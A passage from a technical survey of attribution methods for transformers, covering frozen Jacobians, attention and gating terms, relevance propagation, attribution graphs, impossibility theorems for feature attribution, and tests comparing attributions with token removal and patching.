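W·Σᵢ αᵣᵢ(xᵢ − μ)δsᵢ.

This is W times the weighted covariance between the embeddings and the changes in their scores. It is zero if all the attended tokens have the same embedding, because moving attention between identical tokens does not change the output. It is also zero if all the scores change by the same amount.

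Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, separate this term according to whether the scores change through the query or through a key. Their formula for the effect of token m on the output at token r is

Jᵣₘ = αᵣₘW + [m = r]·WΣᵣW_QKᵀ + αᵣₘW(xₘ − μ)(W_QKᵀxᵣ)ᵀ.

Σᵣ is the weighted covariance matrix of the embeddings, W_QK is the matrix that computes a score from two embeddings, and [m = r] is 1 if the changed token is the one that asks the query and 0 otherwise. In the example with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the derivatives of the second token's output are:

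| | Value (frozen Jacobian) | Query | Key | Full Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with respect to x₁ | 0.881 | 0 | 0.210 | 1.091 |
| with respect to x₂ | 0.119 | 0.420 | −0.210 | 0.329 |

Raising x₁ increases the attention to the first token, which has the larger value, so the output rises by more than the frozen Jacobian predicts. Raising x₂ has two opposing effects on the weights. It shifts attention toward the first token through the query and toward the second token through the key. Multiplying the full Jacobian by the inputs gives 3.60, but the true output is 2.76.

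The missing term can determine whether a small difference grows or shrinks. In the earlier case of x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0, the frozen Jacobian halves a small change in x₂, while the full derivative, which includes 25 from the query term, multiplies it by 25.5. Do and Thai call such a reversal a gating-induced regime switch, and they derive an eigenvalue condition that determines whether it can occur in a given layer. They tested their predictions by making small changes to activations in four transformer architectures. Random search often missed the directions in which changes shrink strongly with fixed weights but grow with full attention, so a few random perturbations aren't enough to rule such directions out.

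The query term's rank is at most the dimension of the space spanned by the differences between the attended embeddings and their average. For a prompt of eight tokens, the rank is at most seven per head, even if the embeddings have thousands of coordinates.

In a network with several attention layers, the missing part also includes combinations. If F is the frozen Jacobian of a layer and G is its missing term, the Jacobian of two layers is

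(F₂ + G₂)(F₁ + G₁) = F₂F₁ + F₂G₁ + G₂F₁ + G₂G₁,

and the frozen Jacobian of the whole network keeps only F₂F₁.

Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much is lost by comparing the lengths of two gradients: one computed with the attention weights and normalization factors frozen, and one that passes only through those factors.

| Task | Other factors frozen | Attention weights and normalization factors frozen |
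|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of short film reviews) | 0.00057 | 10.35 |
| IMDB (sentiment of longer reviews) | 0.00015 | 1.55 |
| English to German translation | 2.26 | 15.05 |

They conclude that the frozen model retains the major causal paths, but the comparison leaves out the mixed terms F₂G₁ and G₂F₁. The first column corresponds to G₂G₁ and the second to F₂F₁. In these models, every path from input to output passes through all the normalization layers, so the first column includes only paths that go through the normalization factor in every one of those layers. That column would be small even if the mixed terms were large.

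In a more informative test, they computed Integrated Gradients with and without frozen attention weights and normalization factors, deleted the highest-scoring tokens, and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. Freezing increased the fall from 43.6 to 45.6 percentage points on SST-2 and from 30.6 to 46.1 on IMDB, and reduced it from 68.2 to 67.9 in translation. The terms that freezing omits were therefore of little use for finding important tokens in these tasks, and sometimes harmful. They may still be important for predicting the effects of small changes.

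### Dividing the biases among the tokens

Yang and colleagues replaced the GELU activations in their RoBERTa sentiment classifiers with ReLU and trained the models further, so their decomposition describes the altered models. Freezing Φ(z) would have made the replacement unnecessary for the basic decomposition.

Their sum has a separate entry for the biases, but they object that this entry also depends on the input, because the input determines which ReLU units are active. Their refined method therefore assigns the bias only what the unit would output from the bias alone, and divides the rest of the output among the inputs.

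For ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), the basic decomposition gives 4 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias. With only the bias of −1 as input, the unit would output 0, so the refined method gives the bias nothing and divides its −1 between the inputs. It can do so in two ways:

- In proportion to the signed contributions, 4 and −1, which gives 2.667 and −0.667. Integrated Gradients gave the same values for this unit, with (0, 0) as the baseline.
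- In proportion to their absolute values, which gives 3.2 and −1.2.

Yang and colleagues prove that only the signed rule makes the contribution of a group of tokens equal the sum of its members' contributions. But this rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, two tokens with contributions of 4 and −3.9 would be assigned 40 and −39 times the bias. Yang and colleagues therefore switch to absolute values when the sum of the contributions is less than a tenth of the sum of their absolute values.

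The decomposition can also be used to compare the contributions of groups of tokens. A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the words it has already produced. One model translated "This hotel is bad" into a German sentence about a quiet, centrally located hotel. In the decomposition of this translation, most of the contribution came from the German words already produced and relatively little from the English sentence. In a correct translation of another sentence, the words already produced contributed a small share except at the end of a word or sentence. Across 100 translations, half of them with this kind of error, the refined decomposition clearly separated the translations with the error from those without it, while Integrated Gradients and deleting one token at a time did not.

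### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each earlier layer. These shares are called relevance. Under the basic rule for a linear layer, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ/zⱼ)·Rⱼ, with zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ.

Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the earlier units in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum. An activation function passes the relevance of its output to its input unchanged.

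This rule gives the same scores as the frozen Jacobian times the input. To see why, let c be a unit's relevance divided by its value. Dividing the formula for Rᵢ by xᵢ gives

cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢcⱼ,

which is how a gradient passes back through a linear layer. If an activation function turns z into a = gz, where g is the secant slope, the relevance R is the same on both sides. The ratio at its input is then R/z = g·R/a, so c is multiplied by g. Relevance propagation is therefore a backward pass with secant slopes in place of tangent slopes. At the output, the relevance equals the value, so c starts at 1.

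In an attention layer, the corresponding rule treats the attention weights as constants, so it passes all the relevance to the values and none to the queries and keys. Another rule divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. If a·sigmoid(b) has a relevance of 1.462, the basic rule treats the gate sigmoid(b) as a constant and gives all 1.462 to a, while the equal division gives 0.731 to each of a and b.

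Other variants treat positive and negative contributions differently or add a small constant to zⱼ to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, so the equality with the frozen Jacobian no longer holds exactly. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an earlier version of relevance propagation for transformers took 3.28 seconds for an average SST-2 example, compared with 0.06 seconds for their own decomposition, and it failed on the longer IMDB reviews. The basic rule needs only one backward pass, as shown above, so the approach isn't inherently this slow.

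### Attention-only models and attribution graphs

Researchers have frozen attention weights to study transformers since at least 2021, when Elhage and colleagues analysed small models with attention layers but no MLPs or normalization layers. Golden presents the detached Jacobian as an extension of their framework to modern models.

With constant attention weights, an attention-only model separates into paths. If A₁ and A₂ are the matrices of two attention layers, acting on all the tokens at once, the model computes

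(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁.

The four terms are the direct path from the embeddings, the two paths through a single layer, and the path through both layers. Researchers can examine each term separately. Freezing gates and divisors allows the same expansion of a full transformer, but each block doubles the number of paths. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers with two blocks each, which gives 2⁵⁶ paths, or about 7 × 10¹⁶.

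Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, limit the number of paths by using a simpler substitute for the MLPs. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, describe how it works. A transcoder is a separate model that learns to approximate an MLP's output as

MLP(h) ≈ Σₖ fₖdₖ + b,

where dₖ is a fixed direction for feature k and fₖ is how active that feature is. Only a few features are active for any one token, and ideally each represents a recognizable concept.

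Transcoders only approximate the MLP outputs, so the replacement model adds an error term at each MLP, equal to the true output minus the transcoder's. If the true output is (3, 1) and the transcoder produces (2.8, 1.3), the error term is (0.2, −0.3). With these terms, the replacement model reproduces the original output for this prompt. The error terms stay constant and features don't explain them, so when they are large, the graph leaves much of the output unexplained.

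The attention weights and normalization divisors also stay constant, so one feature affects the input of a later feature linearly, and each edge of the graph gives the size of that contribution. The activation of a feature is still a nonlinear function of its input. The graph is therefore linear only between features and only within the replacement model, whereas Golden's matrices are linear from the embeddings to the output of the original model. But the graph shows intermediate steps that Golden's matrices combine into a single matrix per token.

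A graph usually explains the logit of the next token, but it can instead explain any linear function of an activation. Palit and colleagues use the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the activations. For the same prompts, they built one graph for the probe and another for the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one graph. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the next token in 92% to 100% of cases and left the probe scores almost unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token.

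The results were less clear for truthfulness. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe's own features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them didn't noticeably change the score.

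## What exactness at one input does and does not establish

The frozen Jacobian reproduces a language model's output almost to the limit of numerical precision. Infinitely many other matrices do the same, but they can give completely different attributions of that output to the inputs.

### Many matrices, one output

Suppose Ax = f(x) at some nonzero input x, and let N be any matrix for which Nx = 0. Then

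(A + N)x = Ax + Nx = f(x),

so A + N is exact too. The difference between any two exact matrices also sends x to zero, so adding every possible N to one exact matrix gives all the others.

Exactness puts one equation on each row of the matrix, and each row has n entries. If the input is a single number, the exact matrix must be f(x)/x. If the input has more entries, n − 1 entries per row remain free. For an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the frozen Jacobian has about 75 million entries, but exactness gives only 3,072 equations.

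One exact matrix requires no knowledge of the network:

f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖².

For any nonzero input vector x, multiplying the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² by x gives f(x), because xᵀx = ‖x‖². We can build this black-box matrix from the input and output alone. It gives input i the contribution f(x)xᵢ²/‖x‖², so larger inputs get a larger share of the output, regardless of how the network uses them.

Exactness throughout a small ball around x is a much stronger property. If Ax′ = f(x′) for every x′ in the ball, then f(x + h) − f(x) = Ah for every small h, with no remainder, so A must be the Jacobian at x by the definition of the derivative. A ReLU network without biases has this property inside each linear region, so the question of which matrix to use doesn't come up there.

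Control engineers face the same ambiguity. They often write the rate of change of a system's state x as A(x)x, known as a state-dependent coefficient form, so that they can apply design methods for linear systems at each state. With two or more state variables, infinitely many choices of A(x) describe the same system, and they generally lead to different controllers. Engineers therefore treat the choice of A(x) as part of the design. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* writes every operation of a transformer in this form, which requires the same kind of choice.

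### What we hold constant

Computing a frozen Jacobian requires choosing which factors to hold constant. The gated unit a·sigmoid(b) outputs 1.462 at a = 2, b = 1. The table compares four exact matrices with the Jacobian for this unit, and the last column gives the change in output each predicts when b rises from 1 to 2.

| | Matrix | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Sum | Predicted change |
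|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate held at 0.731 | (0.731, 0) | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 | 0 |
| a held at 2 | (0, 1.462) | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| Equal split | (0.366, 0.731) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 | 0.731 |
| Black-box matrix | (0.585, 0.292) | 1.170 | 0.292 | 1.462 | 0.292 |
| Jacobian | (0.731, 0.393) | 1.462 | 0.393 | 1.855 | 0.393 |

The true change is 0.299. The black-box matrix comes closest, but only by coincidence. If b rises by 0.1 instead, its error is 24%, about ten times the Jacobian's. (Integrated Gradients provides another exact matrix for this unit, since the output at its zero baseline is 0.)

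The second row replaces the sigmoid with a straight line from the origin, which may look contrived because sigmoid(0) is ½ and the entry for b would be about 100 at b = 0.01. The SwiGLU layers of language models avoid this problem because both branches are zero at zero. At u = 1, v = 2, SiLU(u)·v also outputs 1.462. Golden freezes the SiLU branch, so v gets all the credit. If we instead freeze v and the sigmoid factor inside the SiLU, u gets all the credit. Both matrices are exact. The usual reason for preferring the first is that people think of v as the value and SiLU(u) as the gate.

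The result can also depend on how someone writes the function. The product ab equals

((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

If we compute the product ab as a weighted sum of squares and freeze one factor of each square, the matrix is (b/2, a/2), and each input gets half the credit. If we multiply a by b directly and freeze b, the matrix is (b, 0), and a gets all the credit. The Jacobian is (b, a) in both cases because it depends only on the function, not on how we compute it.

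### The error for small changes

When the input changes by h, the output changes by Jh + r(h), where r(h) is the remainder. A matrix A predicts Ah, so its error is

(J − A)h + r(h).

For the Jacobian, the first term is zero and the error shrinks faster than h. For any other matrix, the first term shrinks only in proportion to h, except in directions where A and J agree. The relative error therefore approaches a fixed percentage instead of zero:

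| Rise in b | True change | Error of the Jacobian | Error with the gate held | Error with a held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.299 | 31% | 100% | 388% |
| 0.1 | 0.0384 | 2.4% | 100% | 281% |
| 0.01 | 0.00392 | 0.23% | 100% | 273% |

The matrix with the gate held fixed predicts the effect of changes in a alone as well as the Jacobian does, because the two have the same entry for a. In general, a frozen Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of small changes that do not alter any frozen factor.

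Golden interprets each row of the exact matrix as the features to which one output unit is selective and invariant, following earlier work on bias-free denoisers. In those denoisers the exact matrix is also the Jacobian, so a small entry means that the output is insensitive to a small change in that input. In a transformer, a small entry needn't mean that. For example, the row (0.731, 0) would wrongly suggest that the gated unit is invariant to b.

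### Constant scores and complete scores

Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the gradient is the same at every input, while the contributions from a complete method vary. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this conflict is unavoidable in general. Their proof covers methods that give one score to each of the D inputs of a piecewise linear function, and it has two premises:

- Weak dependence: within a region where f(x) = w·x + b, the scores depend only on w and b, and not on where in the region x lies.
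- Completeness: some fixed rule recovers f(x) from the scores and x. This is broader than requiring the scores to add up to the output, since the rule may multiply each score by its input first.

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. A region's w and b consist of D + 1 numbers, but there are only D scores. Two different pairs, (w, b) and (w′, b′), must therefore lead to the same scores.
2. By completeness, the rule gives the same output for both pairs, so w·x + b = w′·x + b′ at every x in the region.
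3. Two affine functions that agree throughout an open region have the same weights and the same constant, which contradicts the first step.

Strictly, the first step needs a further premise, such as that the scores vary continuously with w and b. Without it, a single contrived score could encode both numbers. For a function of one input with w = 0.25 and b = 0.71, we could alternate the digits to get 0.2751, from which a rule can recover both w and b.

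Networks without biases are an exception. Only the D weights remain, and the gradient satisfies both premises because it is constant within the region and its product with x is the output. The gradient × input scores still vary within the region. Another exception occurs when the input and the baseline lie in the same region and the rule only has to recover the difference between their outputs. The input gradient and the bias-gradients together avoid the conflict by scoring the biases as well as the inputs. The FullGrad saliency map merges them into one score per pixel, so it can't satisfy both premises.

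Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). They call this counter-intuitive because the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points.

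Their function drops to zero everywhere else, which a ReLU network can't reproduce, but the continuous function

x₁ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1)

matches it in both regions. Each input now has its own terms, and Integrated Gradients returns their value. At (1.5, 1.5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by exactly 2.5, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3.5. The contributions are therefore correct for removing an input, just as the gradient is correct for changing one slightly. The theorem rules out a single set of scores that does both jobs, but it doesn't show that either set is wrong.

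### Rising or falling?

Complete contributions may not even show whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, which may be a single input.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of functions of one input each, input j gets the same contribution as it would from its own function alone.

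Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input over all combinations of the others.

In their setting, a user sees only the contributions and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output depends on input j within a distance δ of its current value. One description might be that the output rises with the input, and the other that it falls. The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must put some probability outside this range, and the set of possible models must include functions that behave in either way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. The proof then goes as follows:

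1. Take a model that depends only on input j. By linearity and completeness, the contribution of j is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline.
2. Keep the function fixed within the range and change its slope outside. This changes the average over the baseline, so the contribution can take any value, although nothing has changed near x.
3. Do this for one function that rises near x and one that falls, and choose the slopes so that the contributions are equal.
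4. A decision based only on the contributions must then be the same for both models.

The probability of recognizing a rising function and the probability of recognizing a falling one, each taken for the model where it is lowest, add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves 1.

For example, take two functions of a single variable x, with a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 1. The first is f(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a contribution of 1 in both cases. Yet their derivatives at x = 1 are 1 and −1, respectively.

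The gradient separates these two functions. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that it also always shows whether the output is sensitive to an input, if the changes are small enough, but in their proof, how small they must be depends on the model. The functions 0 and 100x² both have a gradient of zero at x = 0, but the second reaches 1 at a distance of 0.1. For one distance to work for a whole class of models, the class needs a bound on its curvature. Günther and colleagues similarly found that bounding the curvature makes gradients informative.

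Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem strengthens the result on weak dependence. A complete and linear method cannot satisfy weak dependence even approximately, because one could then infer something about the weights from its scores. The theorem also goes beyond the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, which shows only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, possibly a distant one.

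The theorem about linearity and completeness doesn't directly apply to the frozen Jacobian, because it treats an attribution as a function of f and a baseline, while a frozen Jacobian also depends on how the network computes f. But we don't need the theorem for a network with one input, because exactness alone requires the matrix to equal f(x)/x, which is 1 for both functions in the example.

### How often the worst case matters

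The theorem is about the least favourable model, so it doesn't establish how well complete methods perform on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse random functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is a standard normal variable. For n = 2, x = 1 and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the contribution is 0.36a − 1 and the derivative is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. For baselines with mean zero whose average nth power is between ½ and 1, the probability of opposite signs is always between 25% and 50%.

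Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method was clearly better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn simpler functions on tabular data. Numerical error may explain part of the failure of Integrated Gradients on images, since the experiments used only 20 points along the path. Sotoudeh and Thakur needed an average of at least 92 for reasonable accuracy on one of the same datasets, though with different networks.

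A different theorem seems to point the other way. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete for one fixed baseline x′, add up when functions add up, and give zero to any input that never affects the output. They write a smooth f as its tangent at x plus the remainder. The tangent is linear, so these properties fix its contributions, and input i gets

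(xᵢ − xᵢ′)·∂f/∂xᵢ + its share of the remainder.

All such methods therefore equal gradient × input, with the input measured from the baseline, plus a correction. If small changes in f cause only small changes in the contributions, a bound on the curvature of f also bounds the correction.

The two theorems are compatible. In the example above, the function that rises and then falls has a kink at 0.9, where its curvature is unbounded. If the curvature is low enough, no such function is possible, and the contributions have to resemble gradient × input.

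The bound is hard to use in practice because it grows with the number of inputs, and image classifiers have over 100,000. Integrated Gradients also doesn't meet the condition about small changes in f. For example, the function 0.001·sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns contributions of 10 to x₁ and −10 to x₂ at (1, 1).

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what a change to the input would do by making the change and running the model. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by at least 0.01. If it can, the output differs from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. A test at a random value in the range therefore detects the effect with a probability of at least 20%, and eleven such tests detect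 it with a probability above 91%. For joint changes to ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit, which concerns correlated features: no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete.

### How the model computed this output

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* claims that the frozen Jacobian not only gives a correct sum but also shows how the model generates its hidden representations for a given input. The paper argues that many methods interpret these representations without addressing how the model generates them.

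There is a good case for this claim. The frozen Jacobian is built from the model's own weight matrices and from the gates, attention weights and divisors of that particular run, whereas the black-box matrix contains nothing from inside the network. Requiring every step to be exact and to keep its form also removes most of the freedom. A linear layer then has to be represented by its own weights. An activation function that acts on each number separately becomes a diagonal matrix, whose entries must be the secant slopes wherever the inputs aren't zero. RMSNorm becomes division by a single number, followed by the learned constants. The main remaining ambiguity is in products, such as the product of the two branches of a SwiGLU layer.

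The frozen Jacobian also gives exact predictions for one kind of intervention. If researchers hold the gates, attention weights and divisors at their recorded values and change the input by h, the output changes by exactly Ah, however large h is. For example, if we hold the gated unit's gate at 0.731 and raise a from 2 to 3 and b from 1 to 2, the output is 2.193, as the frozen matrix predicts. The same input change gives 2.642 in the unaltered unit.

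The frozen Jacobian explains how the model combined the values that its gates and attention weights let through. It doesn't explain why the gates and weights were what they were, which is sometimes more important. At a = 2, b = −5, the gate is almost shut and the output is 0.013. The frozen matrix credits all of this to a and nothing to b, although b keeps the output from being close to 2. In a language model, a word that directs attention to another token but passes on little of its own value would likewise get little credit for its effect.

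One way to fill the gap is to attribute the attention scores separately. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so it is exactly linear in either one when the other is frozen. This would show which inputs produced a score, but as with any product, the credit can be divided between the two factors in more than one way.

The black-box matrix is also a useful control for the evidence that the frozen Jacobian is meaningful. Its part for each token has rank one, with the token's own embedding as the input direction and the model's output vector as the output direction. Translating these directions into words would give words from the prompt and likely next words, which is much of what Golden finds for the largest singular vectors. In 21 of 100 short phrases, the leading output directions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 both matched common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". The black-box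 matrix would presumably produce similar lists. A stable rank of 1.01 isn't distinctive either, since the black-box matrix's is exactly 1.

The smaller singular vectors are more interesting, because the black-box matrix has only one nonzero singular value per token. In 14 of the phrases, these vectors differed strongly between the two models. After "Should take", the word lists for Llama 3's vectors included "discipline" and "responsibility", while those for Qwen 3's included "refuge". *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* describes this as a contrast between abstract and direct meanings, a judgement based on reading the lists. Removing one of these directions from the activations and rerunning the model would test whether the model uses it.

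The same control would help with the steering experiments. The black-box matrix for "The Golden Gate", applied to another prompt of the same length, only returns a multiple of the model's activation for "The Golden Gate". If this matrix steers as well as the frozen Jacobian, successful steering is no evidence about which factors were right to freeze.

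## Experiments that test attributions against interventions

Researchers can check an attribution by changing an input or an activation, running the network again and comparing the change in output with the attribution scores. The tests differ in what they change and what they replace it with, and a method can do well in one test and badly in another.

### Leave-one-out, ordered removal and patching

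In a leave-one-out test, researchers remove one token or pixel and record how far the output falls. They repeat this for every token or pixel and compare the true effects with the attribution scores, usually by correlation. The test needs a separate run for each removal, so it takes much more computation than a gradient. For one short prompt, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass that scores every token.

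In an ordered removal test, or deletion test, researchers remove the inputs with the highest scores first and measure how quickly the output falls. They can also remove the inputs with the lowest scores first, and then the output should fall as slowly as possible. Insertion tests start from an empty input and add the inputs back. These tests use only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the results.

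Activation patching instead measures the effect of a difference between two prompts, not the effect of an absence.

Leave-one-out and ordered removal can disagree even when each score is the true effect of removing that input alone. The function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1). Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so each leave-one-out effect is zero, but setting both inputs to zero lowers the output to 0. Two words of praise in a film review may interact in the same way. The gradient at (1, 1) is also zero for both inputs, so it matches the leave-one-out effects and doesn't reflect the joint effect.

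### Why a correct slope can mispredict a removal

Replacing a token's embedding with zeros moves the embedding by its entire length. The bound on the error of the Jacobian's linear approximation grows with the square of that distance, so an approximation that is accurate for small changes may be far off when the token is removed.

In the earlier attention example, the two tokens have the values 3 and 1, and the second token's output is 2.76. Multiplying the Jacobian by the first input predicts that removing the first token lowers the output by 3.27. The true effect depends on what removal means:

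- Setting the first token's embedding to zero lowers the output by 2.03. The token still receives 27% of the attention.
- Masking the token, so that it can't receive any attention, lowers the output by 1.76. The second token then attends only to itself.

For a single attention layer, the effect of masking has a simple formula. If a token has attention weight α and value v, and the output is y, masking the token lowers the output by

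α(v − y)/(1 − α).

The frozen Jacobian gives a token with attention weight α and value v a contribution of αv. Masking the token removes this contribution but also redistributes its attention weight among the remaining tokens, so masking has no effect when v equals the attention output y, however large αv is.

### Jacobian Scopes on LAMBADA and IWSLT2017

Liu and colleagues tested their three Jacobian Scopes by ordered removal in six language models. They used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, which consists of stories whose last word depends on distant context, and IWSLT2017, which consists of German talks followed by English translations. They set the embeddings of the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. They then combined the three falls into one area score.

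The table gives the size of this score for random removal, for the better of Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, and for Fisher Scope. A larger number means a larger fall.

| Model | LAMBADA: random | Best baseline | Fisher Scope | IWSLT2017: random | Best baseline | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
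| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.20 |

Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the best baseline in each of the 12 settings. The Scope was significantly better in ten. The result for Qwen2.5 1.5B on IWSLT2017 was inconclusive (p = 0.12), and Integrated Gradients was clearly better for Gemma-3 4B on the same dataset. Choosing the best of three Scopes on the same passages used in the test gives the Scopes some advantage. But this doesn't explain the overall pattern, because Fisher Scope alone has a better average than both baselines in 11 settings.

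All these methods are far better than random removal, and the choice between them usually changes the score by only a few per cent. The largest gain over a baseline, about 12%, came from Temperature Scope in Qwen2.5 3B on LAMBADA.

Fisher and Temperature Scope do well without using the correct token, even though the test measures that token's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's likely predictions depend on the same input tokens that shift its whole output distribution.

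They also repeated the test using the embedding of a padding token (which fills up short inputs) instead of zeros. A Scope method then had the best or joint best average in all 12 settings, including the one where Integrated Gradients had won. But for Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, the methods scored between 0.80 and 0.81, whereas with zeros Integrated Gradients had scored 0.69 and Fisher Scope 1.67. The choice of replacement can therefore affect scores much more than the choice of method.

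Liu and colleagues argue that success in this test shows that local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. The evidence supports using local sensitivity to find the most important tokens. It doesn't show that the scores predict how much the output falls when one of those tokens is removed, because the test doesn't use the size of the scores.

### Constant attention weights and leave-one-out

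Two versions of relevance propagation for transformers differ in how they handle attention. CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022) holds the attention weights constant, as the frozen Jacobian does. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) divides relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back to the queries and keys through a linear approximation of the softmax.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP scores with leave-one-out in BERT-base, an older language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The first test masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the predicted class's logit with the LRP scores. The second removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. In the table, the gap is the area score for removing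 the least relevant tokens first minus the score for removing the most relevant first, so a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

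(Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the values.)

Treating attention weights as constant more than doubles the correlation with leave-one-out on the short reviews of SST, but hardly changes it on the longer reviews of IMDB. The paper's introduction describes CP-LRP as worse than AttnLRP on insertion and deletion, but its results support this only for SST, where the difference is small. On SST, AttnLRP is better at putting the most relevant tokens first, while CP-LRP is better at putting the least relevant last. On IMDB, CP-LRP is better at both.

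The last row is a reason to be cautious about the tests. Ranking tokens by their true individual effects, measured by leave-one-out, gives a smaller gap than either version of relevance propagation, and on IMDB the gap is less than half as large. Long reviews probably repeat their verdict, so removing one word rarely matters. The IMDB comparison is also uneven because the ordered test removes blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removes single tokens.

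To find where AttnLRP goes wrong, You and colleagues held the attention weights constant in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, holding them constant in the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than with all 12, while the first six gave 0.29. They conclude that the later layers cause most of the error. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. The best correlation, 0.30, came from holding the weights constant in the first seven to nine layers, and holding them constant in only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

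AttnLRP's softmax rule can also give different scores when we add the same number to every attention logit, even though this leaves the attention weights unchanged. Suppose two logits are 1 and 0, and the relevance that reaches their weights is 1 and 0. The rule gives the logits relevance scores of 0.269 and 0. If we add 10 to both logits, the scores become 2.96 and −2.69. BERT's key bias adds the same amount to all the logits of one query, so it can change the scores even though it has no effect on the output.

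Equal division has a similar weakness. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, it assigns the factors scores of 6, 6 and 12 if we multiply the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if we start with the last two. Setting any factor to zero lowers the output by 24 in either case. You et al. trained a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax, then computed the same function with its matrix products in two different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither set's correlation with leave-one-out scores exceeded 0.08 in absolute value. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method whose scores don't depend on how the function is computed can still fail to predict the effects of removal.

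### Attribution patching and relevance patching

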